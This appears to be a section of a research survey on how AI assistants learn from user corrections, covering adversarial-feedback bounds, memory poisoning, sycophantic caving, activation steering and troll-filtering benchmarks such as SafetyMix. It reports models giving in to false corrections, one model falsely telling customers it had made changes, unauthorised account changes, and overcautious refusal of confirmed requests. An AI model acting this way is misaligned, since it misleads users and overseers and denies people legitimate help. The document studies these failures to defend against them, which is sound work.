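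Other researchers allow for an adversary who picks the worst moments to lie. They measure the damage as regret, the total amount by which the system's choices fall short of the best ones. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider a system that offers two answers in each of T rounds and learns which one the user prefers. The adversary sees the answers and the true preference, and can reverse up to C of the labels. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of their algorithm is at most

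d√T / κ + dC / κ

Here d is the number of features that describe an answer, and κ is a lower limit on how strongly users' choices respond to differences in quality. The result assumes that quality is a weighted sum of known features and that all true preferences share the same weights. Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better.

With d and κ set to 1, learning from entirely truthful feedback over a million rounds incurs about 1,000 units of regret, and a thousand reversed labels add about 1,000 more. If 1% of the labels are false, C is 10,000, and the false labels account for most of the regret. Collecting more data at the same error rate doesn't fix this, because C grows in proportion to T. The guaranteed average loss per round levels off near the share of false labels instead of shrinking to zero.

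The algorithm is robust because it gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, where one false label could do the most damage. Comparisons about a new or recently changed limit may well be uncertain, so the lower weight could also slow learning from truthful corrections about that limit.

Medical advice needs protection against rare bad outcomes as well as a good average. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) derives a bound on the performance lost by a system judged on the average of its worst outcomes. When only the worst 1% of outcomes count, the part of the bound due to ordinary learning is 10 times as high as when all outcomes count, and the part due to false labels is 100 times as high. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on the number of false labels in advance.

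Extra sources help up to a point. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, let M sources label every comparison over K rounds. Each source may deviate from the ideal preference probabilities by a total of at most ω. Their algorithm's regret is on the order of

√(K / M) + ω

and they show that both terms are unavoidable. With a million rounds, 100 sources and an ω of 50, this comes to about 150. A learner that simply pools the labels as if they were unbiased can do far worse, with regret on the order of ω√K, here 50,000. More sources reduce the random error but leave ω untouched. The theorem also assumes that the sources' errors are independent and that every source labels every comparison. Karl's accounts break the first assumption, and ordinary chat users break the second.

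When developers train on a fixed set of comparisons, the harm from corrupted data also depends on how well the data cover possible situations. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) proves a bound on the loss that is nearly proportional to the corrupted share if coverage is uniform. Earlier bounds under weaker coverage grow with the square root of that share. With 1% of the data corrupted, the first bound scales with 1% and the second with 10%.

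All these bounds limit total or average loss. One wrong dose limit among a million answers would hardly change either, so the bounds give little protection to people who ask about that medicine.

### Learning at two speeds

The system can apply a lesson to one user before applying it to everyone. It can use Ruth's correction immediately in her own conversations, as a personal update, and count it as a single report towards a shared update.

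This works best for preferences, on which the user is the authority. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, designed an assistant that keeps a local record of which tools a user has approved for each kind of task. Feedback changes only that record, not the remote language model. They prove that if the record becomes accurate over time, the assistant eventually matches the user's habits more closely than the language model would alone. If feedback is noisy or habits change, the guarantee holds only when the record's remaining error is less than half the language model's own shortfall.

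*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a slower, shared stage. The system first revises a user's own store of working methods, then decides separately whether each accepted revision belongs in a common pool. Personal preferences never leave the user's store. In tests with four language models, access to the pool raised the share of correct steps on websites by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points over private memory alone. It helped most when a user had little relevant experience. In one of the other tests, the system learned only from tasks that had received full marks, so the benchmark's grades had already separated good lessons from bad ones, but nobody grades Ruth's message.

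A shared stage also has to check how widely a lesson applies, even if every user is honest and right. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital database assistant that learns from one user that "last year" means the past 12 months, then applies that meaning when a colleague means the calendar year. In tests with lessons chosen as likely to cause such mix-ups, 57–71% of later answers were wrong. Rewriting lessons before storing them, to remove details specific to one user, cut the rate from 57% to 6% in a workplace chat system. In one of the hospital databases, where the memory also held program code, it cut the rate only from 71% to 33%.

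*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) uses separate checks for storing an item privately and for promoting it to a team's memory. It can also quarantine a suspicious item so that agents cannot use it. This suits a correction like Ruth's, which may be true but has too little support to share. Such checks delay learning, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that no benchmark yet measures the harm from that delay.

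### Harm to the person who taught the lesson

A personal update protects other people from Karl's mistake but may make things worse for Karl. If he believes that the limit is 60 mg, an assistant that remembers his correction will confirm it whenever he asks, and he may well pass the figure on to his family.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception, had three commercial memory systems extract and store notes from them, and then asked a related question. On science and medicine questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without any history, it switched to the user's wrong answer 1.1% of the time when it could read the whole conversation and 2.6–3.7% of the time when it had only the stored notes. On moral questions, the rate was 5.7% with the whole conversation and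 18–41% with only the notes. The notes often recorded the user's claim but left out the assistant's objection.

The increase on factual questions is small, but the model already knew the answers to these questions. If a limit had changed after its training, the model would have little knowledge to weigh against Karl's claim. The same mechanism also helps users who are right. When the stored belief was correct, the models corrected 38–43% of their wrong answers on science and medicine. Refusing to remember factual corrections would protect Karl but deny Ruth this benefit.

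The system could instead record who made the claim and that nobody has confirmed it. *MAPLE-Guard* does something like this by attaching a notice to risky items that marks them as unverified evidence. *ClawMMU*, by contrast, gives user messages the highest authority, which would be wrong for a claim about a dose limit. An assistant that had stored "Karl says the limit is 60 mg; unconfirmed" could remind him of the disagreement and suggest that he ask a pharmacist. If he withdraws the claim, the assistant should record that too. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, one memory system's rate of wrong switches on moral questions fell from 42% to 7% when the user had admitted the mistake.

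## Experiments inside one conversation: do models accept true corrections and resist false ones?

The chatbot has to reply to Ruth's or Karl's message before a system can store it or train on it. Researchers can test this step with little effort by asking a model a question whose answer they know, objecting to its reply, and seeing what it answers next. They measure the cave rate, which is the share of right answers that the model gives up after the objection, and the repair rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it corrects.

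### Discrimination and willingness to change

Suppose model A accepts 90% of truthful corrections and 60% of misleading ones, while model B accepts 50% and 20%. Model A is slightly better at telling the two kinds apart, even though it accepts more misleading ones. If its developers made it strict enough to accept only 20% of misleading corrections, it would still accept about 57% of truthful ones, compared with B's 50%.

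That estimate comes from signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models. The theory treats each decision as a comparison between an amount of evidence and a threshold. Here the evidence is whatever makes the user seem right. It varies from case to case along a bell curve, and its average is higher when the user really is right. The distance between the two averages, in units of the curves' spread, is called d′ (d-prime):

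d′ = z(share of truthful corrections accepted) − z(share of misleading corrections accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 20% becomes −0.84. Model A has a d′ of 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.0, and model B has a d′ of 0 + 0.84, or about 0.8. A model that accepts true and false corrections equally often has a d′ of zero, however many it accepts. d′ does not measure a model's overall willingness to change its answer, which depends on its threshold.

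A test that uses only misleading corrections would give 60% for model A and 20% for model B, but it could not show whether B is more discerning or just more stubborn. A model that ignored every user would get a perfect score. Much of the early research used tests like this. Laban and colleagues (2023) found that simply asking "Are you sure?" often led models to drop correct answers. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that commercial assistants commonly adopt users' views, and traced this partly to human raters who reward agreement.

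The ratings may contribute less to the tendency than that suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at successive stages of training and found the tendency largely in place before preference tuning, which had little or no effect on it on most benchmarks. Models seem to see most of the flattering examples earlier, when developers train them on sample conversations.

### Objections without reasons

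Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both cave and repair rates. Lee put multiple-choice questions to four open models, OLMo-2 7B and three sizes of Qwen3, with up to eight billion parameters. After each answer, right or wrong, the user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a free reply of limited length, and Lee read its final choice from the probabilities the model assigned to the four options.

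The length limit mattered a great deal. The table compares short and long replies to the same questions. A token is a word or part of a word, MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects, and ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Cave rate | Repair rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
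| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

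When allowed to reason, the Qwen models repaired more than 40% of their wrong answers, while their cave rates changed much less. If a repair counts as accepting a truthful correction, d′ for Qwen3-4B on MMLU rises from about 0.2 to about 0.9. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) similarly reports that models switched more readily when their first answer was wrong, and that step-by-step reasoning did more to keep them from abandoning right answers than wrong ones.

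Uncertainty does not explain all the caving. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers it had assigned at least 90% probability. An apology is also not a reliable sign of caving. OLMo-2 opened 80% of its long replies on MMLU by conceding to the user ("You're right", "I apologize"), but dropped only about a fifth of its right answers.

A model can also appear to fix its mistakes because of how its answers are graded. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), the model Hy3 seemed to gain 27.5 points on MMLU at its second attempt. But it never changed its answer when both replies contained a readable one. The gain probably came from first replies that ran out of space before stating an answer. Lee avoided this problem by reading the model's choice from the probabilities it gave each option.

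Whether an objection helps overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Let *a* be that share, *c* the repair rate and *k* the cave rate. The model repairs a share *c* of its wrong answers, which make up 1 − *a* of the total, and loses a share *k* of its right ones:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

For every 1,000 questions with long replies, Qwen3-4B first got 660 right and 340 wrong. It then repaired 43.2% of the 340, which is 147, and lost 13.6% of the 660, which is 90. The net gain is 57 questions, or 5.7 points. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

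a = c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B, the break-even accuracy is 0.432 / 0.568, or 76%. The model's accuracy is lower, at 66%, so the objection helps. With short replies, the break-even accuracy drops to 59%, and the same objection does harm.

Lee objected to every answer, but real users choose which answers to dispute. For a deployed model, *a* should therefore be the share of disputed answers that are right. If users mostly dispute errors, reconsidering helps even a model that gives in easily. But it can do harm when trolls target right answers, even if the model is often wrong.

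The rule also explains why challenges can hurt accurate models more. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* describes a test in which four chatbots from 2024–25 answered 237 exam questions and then faced three rounds of challenges. Gemini 2.0 Pro had about 205 right answers at first, lost 43 of them and repaired 10 wrong ones. Sider Fusion started with about 142, lost 27 and repaired 25. The two models caved on similar shares of their right answers (21% and 19%) and repaired similar shares of their wrong ones (31% and 26%), so most of the difference comes from how many answers each had right at first.

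Larger commercial models can also become less accurate when a user objects without giving a reason. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), three models from late 2025 all became less accurate after the user replied "You are wrong!" Each corrected 11 wrong answers, but Gemini 3 Pro gave up 14 of its 169 right answers, GPT-5.2 gave up 30 of 133, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 93 of 131.

When a bare objection does help, it does so only by prompting the model to recheck its answer. Rechecking can uncover an arithmetic slip or a misread question, but it cannot supply a dose limit that the regulator set after the training text ended.

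### Steering a model away from caving

Some researchers try to reduce caving through activation steering, which changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. They calculate the average difference in these numbers between cases where the model held firm and cases where it gave way, then add that difference to the model's activations while it replies.

When Lee steered Qwen3-4B in this way, its cave rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but its repair rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same. In Qwen3-8B the learned direction had little effect, and in OLMo-2 it did no better than a random one. In most of these tests, Lee read the model's answer immediately, without letting it reason first, so the results may not apply well to models that can write a full reply. In a separate test, the internal signals that predicted repair also helped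 predict caving when replies were cut short, but not when the model could finish its reply.

Steering would be more useful if the system applied it only to right answers. Lee trained a gate to predict from the model's internal state which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the gate rated the right one higher about 81% of the time. With this gate, steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by no more than 0.4 points and Qwen3-8B's by no more than 1.0. With a perfect gate, the gains would have been 6.9 and 1.5 points. For the smaller model, then, the main obstacle was identifying which answers were right.

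Steering can also make a model reject true statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented Llama-3-8B with a user who took one side of a topic in one conversation and the opposite side in another. When asked to talk like a friend, the model agreed with whichever side the user took about 93% of the time on matters of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs. It almost always rejected clear falsehoods, such as a flat Earth. Steering cut its agreement on matters of taste by 89%, but also cut its agreement with plainly correct statements by 14%.

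Under a neutral prompt, the model rarely flattered the user, agreeing with only 5% of the same opinions. With that prompt, steering at half the strength reduced its agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70%. A test with only false statements would have missed this drop, because the model already rejected those. Buchan studied only one small model in detail, and the same method barely worked on a second.

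### Objections that name an answer

Ruth and Karl each name a figure when they object. *Not One Belief* separated the effect of the disagreement from that of the stated answer and found that, for short factual questions, the stated answer accounts for almost all of the combined effect. The results in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) are less uniform. For two of three older open models, objections without content overturned the fewest answers, but for Llama-3.1-8B they overturned 38.6%, slightly more than a single wrong opinion did (32.8%).

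Naming a specific answer makes a user more persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong, unless the model can judge the answer itself. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models. They asked each question four times and kept only the questions that the model answered the same way every time. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user's wording was the same in both cases, so the model could tell true corrections from false ones only by their content.

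| Model | Misleading corrections accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro | at most 25% | 1.5–1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 53–81% | below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55–97% | below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96–100% | too few refusals to estimate |

A d′ of 1.65, in the middle of the GPT-6 range, would mean, for example, accepting 73% of truthful corrections and 15% of misleading ones. All the other models accepted at least 79% of truthful corrections, so a test that used only truthful corrections would have made the GPT-6 models look worst. Basta and colleagues point out that the truthful and misleading corrections concern different questions, which may differ in difficulty, and that this weakens the comparison.

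Some users also cited a textbook, without reporting what it said. Basta and colleagues chose a real textbook when the user was right and invented one when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised real titles could have used them to judge the correction. But citations made five of the seven models more likely to accept corrections, and four became worse at telling true corrections from false ones. Karl could exploit this by citing a plausible reference book for his 60 mg figure.

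More forceful wording made little difference. Only Ministral 14B became more likely to give way as the pressure rose, and the two GPT-6 models became less likely. Models that gave way usually did so at the first objection.

Much longer conversations can still lead a model to accept false statements. Rodriguez and colleagues repeated 100 false statements up to 50 times each to seven models, of which DeepSeek-R1 was the newest. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but affirmed 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Averaged over all turns, the models affirmed between 0.08% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 12.3% (GPT-3.5) of the statements. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

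In a second test, with increasingly argumentative prompts, DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods on 22.2% of turns, but sarcasm made many of its replies hard to classify. Kelley adds in *Study*, the University of Arizona's account of the work, that all seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which is a concern for rarely used medicines. Because every statement was false, Claude's low rate could reflect good judgment or a general reluctance to agree.

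A model may accept a user's claim even when it can identify the claim as false. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology had chatbots write true and false statements about films and books, check them in a separate conversation, and then respond to a user who asserted the false ones. The chatbots sometimes accepted statements they had already marked as false, according to the researchers' account in Stuff (2026).

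Telling a model to be careful mostly makes it accept fewer corrections, true and false alike, rather than making it better at telling them apart. Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that held up on re-examination. When a user claimed authority, Llama's acceptance of misleading corrections fell from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of truthful ones also fell, from 99% to 38%. Its ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, improved under some kinds of pressure, partly because it had previously accepted almost everything. GPT-6 Luna accepted fewer corrections of both kinds and became no better at telling them apart, while the smallest Ministral model barely changed. Lee's simpler instruction, not to change an answer without a reason, had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B.

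### Training models to accept and to resist

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to train models to tell true corrections from false ones. They had two models debate trivia questions and scored each reply by whether it was right and how many right answers followed from it. They then used preference tuning to favour the higher-scoring replies. They trained one version only on examples of resisting wrong answers, one only on examples of accepting right ones, and one on an equal mix. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

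| Training | Cave rate | Repair rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 59% | −0.4 |
| Accepting only | 72% | 57% | −0.4 |
| Resisting only | 45% | 19% | −0.7 |
| Both | 38% | 60% | 0.6 |

The untrained model gave up right answers more often than it repaired wrong ones. Training it only to resist corrections lowered the cave rate by 28 percentage points, which would have looked like a success in a test with only false corrections, but the model got worse at telling true corrections from false ones. Only mixed training improved this ability. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it lowered the cave rate from 45% to 20% and raised the repair rate from 62% to 69%.

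Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made the mixed-trained 8B model switch answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the other speaker's predicted 96% of its decisions. How confident the other speaker sounded did not matter. This rule is sensible for trivia, where a model often recognises the right answer when someone suggests it, but it makes the model depend on its training text. If a dose limit had changed recently, the model would give neither Ruth's figure nor Karl's a higher probability than 40 mg.

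Later work confirms that one-sided training can make models reject valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models trained on examples of disagreeing with users accepted only 27–47% of valid corrections. SMART, a method that trains the reasoning leading up to the answer, raised this to 65–80%, and the models still resisted false claims.

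However, training on both kinds of example doesn't always work. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how four small open models responded to a user suggesting a wrong answer without support, and to a note containing real evidence for the right one. Before any training, three of the models gave up 50–74% of their right answers in response to the unsupported suggestions, and the fourth, Qwen3-8B, gave up 17%. When given the evidence, the four models corrected 54–64% of their wrong answers.

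Ma and colleagues then trained each model on four datasets. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure, its cave rate on a fact-checking dataset fell by 33 points, but its repair rate also fell, by about 50 points. When they trained for both goals at once, at least one of the two rates failed to improve in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure well from the start, did worst.

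One reason may be that many of the same neurons contribute to both caving and updating on evidence. Of the 50 neurons that contributed most to caving on one dataset, between 32 and 45 were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating on evidence. But this analysis compared the probabilities of two fixed answers immediately after the user's message, with no reasoning first. Lee found caving and repair linked in short replies, which are similar to this setup, so the overlap may matter less in models that reason at length before answering.

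### Evidence and the answer key

A model should respond to good evidence whoever supplies it, but in practice the source matters. When Ma and colleagues presented the same note as the user's own claim ("I think...") rather than as a reference note, repair rates fell by 7 to 15 points. Some caution makes sense, since anyone can make a claim. Given this effect, Ruth would do better to paste the regulator's notice than to summarise it.

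Researchers disagree about what counts as the right response to a document. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) presents a method meant to reduce both caving and stubbornness. It tests models with passages that deliberately contradict the facts, and counts a model as stubborn if it keeps its original, true answer. This measures whether a model can use a supplied text, which is useful when the text is reliable. But a model with a perfect score would also adopt 60 mg from a notice Karl had forged.

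Corrections can also remove evidence. Suppose the chatbot supports its 40 mg answer with both a leaflet and the regulator's register, and a user points out that the leaflet has been withdrawn. If the register still lists 40 mg, the answer should stand. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open models on a simple version of this problem. The models had to choose the candidate with priority or, if no candidate had priority, the one with the highest score. The user then withdrew the statement about priority. When this changed the right answer, the models got it right 93% of the time, but when the candidate who had been given priority also had the highest score, so that the answer should have stayed the same, they got it right only 47% of the time. They seem to have taken the withdrawal as a sign that the answer was wrong. When the models wrote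 out brief reasoning first, the 47% rose to 75%.

Models do much better when a rule specifies exactly which evidence counts. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents. The rules allowed a change to an account only after a system message, which the customer could not forge, confirmed the customer's identity. Five models never made a change without this confirmation in 960 attempts each, and they carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which had accepted nearly every misleading correction in the question test. A chatbot could follow a similar rule for dose limits and change its answer only if a search of the regulator's site confirms the new figure.

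Two smaller models did worse. Ministral 3B made 58 unauthorised changes in 672 conversations, 45 of them after a customer claimed authority. Ministral 8B refused half of the confirmed requests, and in another fifth it falsely told the customer that it had made the change.

In all these experiments, the researchers could score the final answer because they knew the right one. A deployed system has no answer key, so it cannot calculate how often it gives in to false corrections or fixes its mistakes after true ones. The experiments also don't show what the models would learn from corrections, because nothing carries over to the next conversation.

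Another model could replace the answer key as the judge, but it may fail on the corrections that matter most. In the experiment with planted errors described earlier, Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases where a large model had fixed the error only when it had the user's feedback. They showed a stronger model the fixed answer and the one written without feedback. The stronger model preferred the fixed answer 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

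The large model also judged pairs of answers from a smaller model, where only one answer in each pair fixed the error. It chose the corrected answer in 88% of cases where it could fix the error without feedback, and in 72% of cases where it needed the feedback. A system that uses such a judge to filter users' corrections is therefore more likely to discard the ones that would teach it something new.

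## Experiments with simulated honest and hostile users

A system can judge the person who sent a correction as well as its content. To test whether this helps, researchers simulate users, some programmed to give true feedback and others false, and check whether an algorithm can tell them apart. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used small classifiers, programs that assign each item to one of a few categories. The error rates are out of date, but the reasons the filters failed still apply.

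### Users who correct a classifier

The trust score described earlier, one of the simplest filters, is the share of a user's labels that match the classifier's own. Lockhart and colleagues tested it with five simulated users who sorted documents by topic. Each document went to one user. Noisy users picked topics at random, while confused users followed a fixed mistaken rule, such as filing every post about medicine under computer graphics.

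One noisy user in five hardly affected the classifier, even without a filter. With four noisy users, the filter clearly helped on news articles but made almost no difference on newsgroup posts. A single confused user did far more damage than a single noisy one. On news articles, the filter undid this damage, and the classifier performed as well as one that was told from the start which users were reliable. On newsgroup posts, the classifier's early mistakes sometimes made it disagree with a reliable user, and the filter then excluded that user's feedback for the rest of the run. Occasionally the classifier ended up worse than one that accepted everyone's feedback.

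The users in that experiment always answered, whereas real users who are satisfied, busy or asleep all look the same to the system. A person who leaves a wrong label on an email may agree with it or may not have opened the email. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *SURF*, extended Dawid and Skene's method to estimate each user's busyness, the probability that the user ignores an item altogether:

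probability of silence = busyness + (1 − busyness) × probability of agreeing

Suppose the classifier is right half the time and a user who never makes mistakes is silent on 60% of items. This fits a busyness of 20%, meaning that the user doesn't check 20% of items. The user is silent on those and on the half of the remaining 80% that the classifier gets right, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The method, called SURF, also uses information about which items a user is silent on. If other people's corrections suggest that a label is wrong and this user has left it unchanged, the user probably didn't check it.

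Lockhart and colleagues simulated 15 users correcting labels for 1,000 images of handwritten digits. In one setting, five users received each image, the classifier was wrong half the time, and the users ignored 30% of images and were wrong about a quarter of the rest. SURF recovered 98.5% of the true labels, Dawid and Skene's method 90.5%, and a majority vote 76%. SURF did badly when users were much worse than the classifier, probably because it misjudged how often users ignored images. In one such setting, users were wrong three-quarters of the time, the classifier was wrong a quarter of the time, and all 15 users answered about every image. SURF recovered 58% of the true labels, while Dawid and Skene's method recovered all of them.

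SURF needs several people to receive the same item, which is easy to arrange in a team's shared inbox but not in private chats.

### SafetyMix

The fullest experiment with helpers and trolls is in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). It introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark in which a classifier learns from users' labels whether an utterance is safe to say. The utterances come from a public collection that crowdworkers wrote for safety research. Half of that collection is ordinary, and half is deliberately hard to judge, such as insults with no rude words.

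Each training set has 200 utterances, about ten from each of roughly 20 simulated users, half of whom are trolls. Another 24 utterances are used to decide when to stop training. The classifier has 128 million parameters, which is small by present standards. Ju and colleagues tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled utterances and averaged its error rates on safe and unsafe ones, so random guessing would score 50%.

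Their filters all rely on cross-validation, which means checking each label with a classifier that has not seen it. The project page by Ju and colleagues gives the procedure with three parts:

1. Split the training utterances into three parts. Train a classifier on two of them and have it predict the labels in the third. Repeat until every utterance has a prediction.
2. Compare the predictions with the users' labels and remove whatever looks suspicious.
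3. Train a classifier on what remains and use it to clean the 24 validation utterances.
4. Train the final classifier on the cleaned data.

Removal by example discards each utterance whose label disagrees with the prediction. Removal by user discards every utterance from a user whose labels disagree too often. The combined method first discards all utterances from the worst users, then the disagreeing utterances from everyone else.

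A gentler method, which Ju and colleagues call soft per-user robust removal, gives every label a score:

score = w × trust in this label + (1 − w) × average trust in the user's other labels

Trust in a label is the probability that the cross-validation classifier assigned to it, and the system removes labels that score below a threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 0.5 and w is also 0.5, so that a label's score is midway between its own trust and the average trust of the user's other labels. If Ruth gives a surprising label with a trust of 0.4, but her other labels average 0.9, it scores 0.65 and the system keeps it. Karl's label is more plausible, with a trust of 0.6, but the system removes it because his other labels average 0.2, which brings its score down to 0.4.

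The table shows the final classifier's error for each kind of troll. Perfect removal uses the answer key to take out the trolls' data.

| Trolls (half of users) | No filter | By example | By user | Combination | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all helpers) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard: flip 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
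| Master: the same, on hard utterances | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy: label 80% at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe: label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe: label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight: supply only subtle unsafe text, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

With standard trolls, 40% of all labels are false and the error rises from 4% to 31%. The combination lowers the error to 12%, which is most of the improvement that perfect removal could give. Removal by user does worse than removal by example against these trolls because it also discards the fifth of their labels that are true. A user's record is most useful when combined with a check on each label.

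Filtering reduced performance by at most two percentage points when everyone was honest. It was much more wasteful against standard trolls, where the combination caught 83% of the bad utterances but only 54% of what it removed was bad. If "bad" means mislabelled, about 80 of the 200 utterances were bad, and the combination discarded roughly 66 of them along with 57 of the 120 correctly labelled ones. The classifier could tolerate losing nearly half of the truthful feedback because it could still learn the general difference between safe and unsafe from the remaining utterances. But a chatbot that lost Ruth's message about the dose limit could not reconstruct it from other users' messages about other medicines.

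No method did better than plain training against gaslight trolls, and most did worse. Only one method matched plain training's 21% error, and it removes nothing, instead blending users' labels with the classifier's own predictions during training. Cross-validation fails here because only trolls supply the subtle insults, and they label all of them safe. A classifier trained on two-thirds of the data learns that such insults are safe, so it agrees with the trolls' labels in the remaining third. Removal by example found only 12% of the gaslight trolls' utterances, and 71% of what it removed was innocent. Ju and colleagues also blame the imbalance between the two labels. Neither explanation fully accounts for the result of removal by user, which removed 63% of the troll utterances and no innocent ones but still had the highest error of all.

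Gaslight trolls succeed by working where no helper contradicts them, as Karl could with a rarely used medicine.

### The BlenderBot 3 conversations

Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on real users of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of 527 user messages from 81 conversations was a good response, and an existing safety classifier scored the same messages. Averaging in the scores of a user's other messages helped to find the bad ones for several settings of the averaging weight. Bad behaviour was therefore concentrated in certain users, as the simulations had assumed. But these users had labelled nothing, so the experiment tested the detection of rude or nonsensical messages, not of false feedback.

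*BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta's report on the chatbot, announced that its developers would filter future training data by user. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, then examined the feedback itself, using 227,000 conversations from the chatbot's first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter met that definition. Crowdworkers judged a sample of the replies to which users had given a thumbs-down and a sample of replies in general. In the general sample, they found 14.5% of replies bad in standard conversations and 22.8% in adversarial ones. One can calculate the likelihood ratio of each kind of complaint from these judgments.

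| User's complaint | Judged bad, standard | Judged bad, adversarial | Likelihood ratio, standard | Likelihood ratio, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 61% | 64% | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| Inappropriate | 56% | 50% | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Nonsensical | 46% | 52% | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Other | 29% | 34% | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Complaints from adversarial conversations were weaker evidence of a bad reply than complaints from standard ones. But people who insult a chatbot apparently are mostly not lying about its replies, so a filter that dropped all their feedback would lose useful information. Even in standard conversations, crowdworkers thought that more than half of the replies marked as nonsensical were fine, although the crowdworkers can be wrong too.

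Xu and colleagues built a reward model from the crowdworkers' verdicts and users' feedback, then used it to train the chatbot. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, up from 85.3%. Because crowdworkers had checked so much of the feedback, this result doesn't show how well a filter works without those checks.

### Several users for each item

Cross-validation depends on honest labels outnumbering false ones. Ilagan tried to do without that condition by having several users label the same utterance. Five users from a simulated pool of 50 labelled each of 200 utterances. Either half or 90% of the pool were trolls, and the rest were helpers, who gave the wrong label 5% of the time. Diligent trolls gave the wrong label 80% or 95% of the time, and lazy trolls answered at random at the same rates.

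Ilagan inferred the true labels with latent class analysis, a close relative of Dawid and Skene's method. Without using the text, it sorts the utterances into two groups and estimates how often each user calls the utterances in each group "safe". If 90% of users are trolls who lie 95% of the time, only 14% of individual labels are true, and a majority vote of five would get about 2% of utterances right. Latent class analysis was highly accurate in this case because the trolls' consistent lies separate the two groups as well as true answers would.

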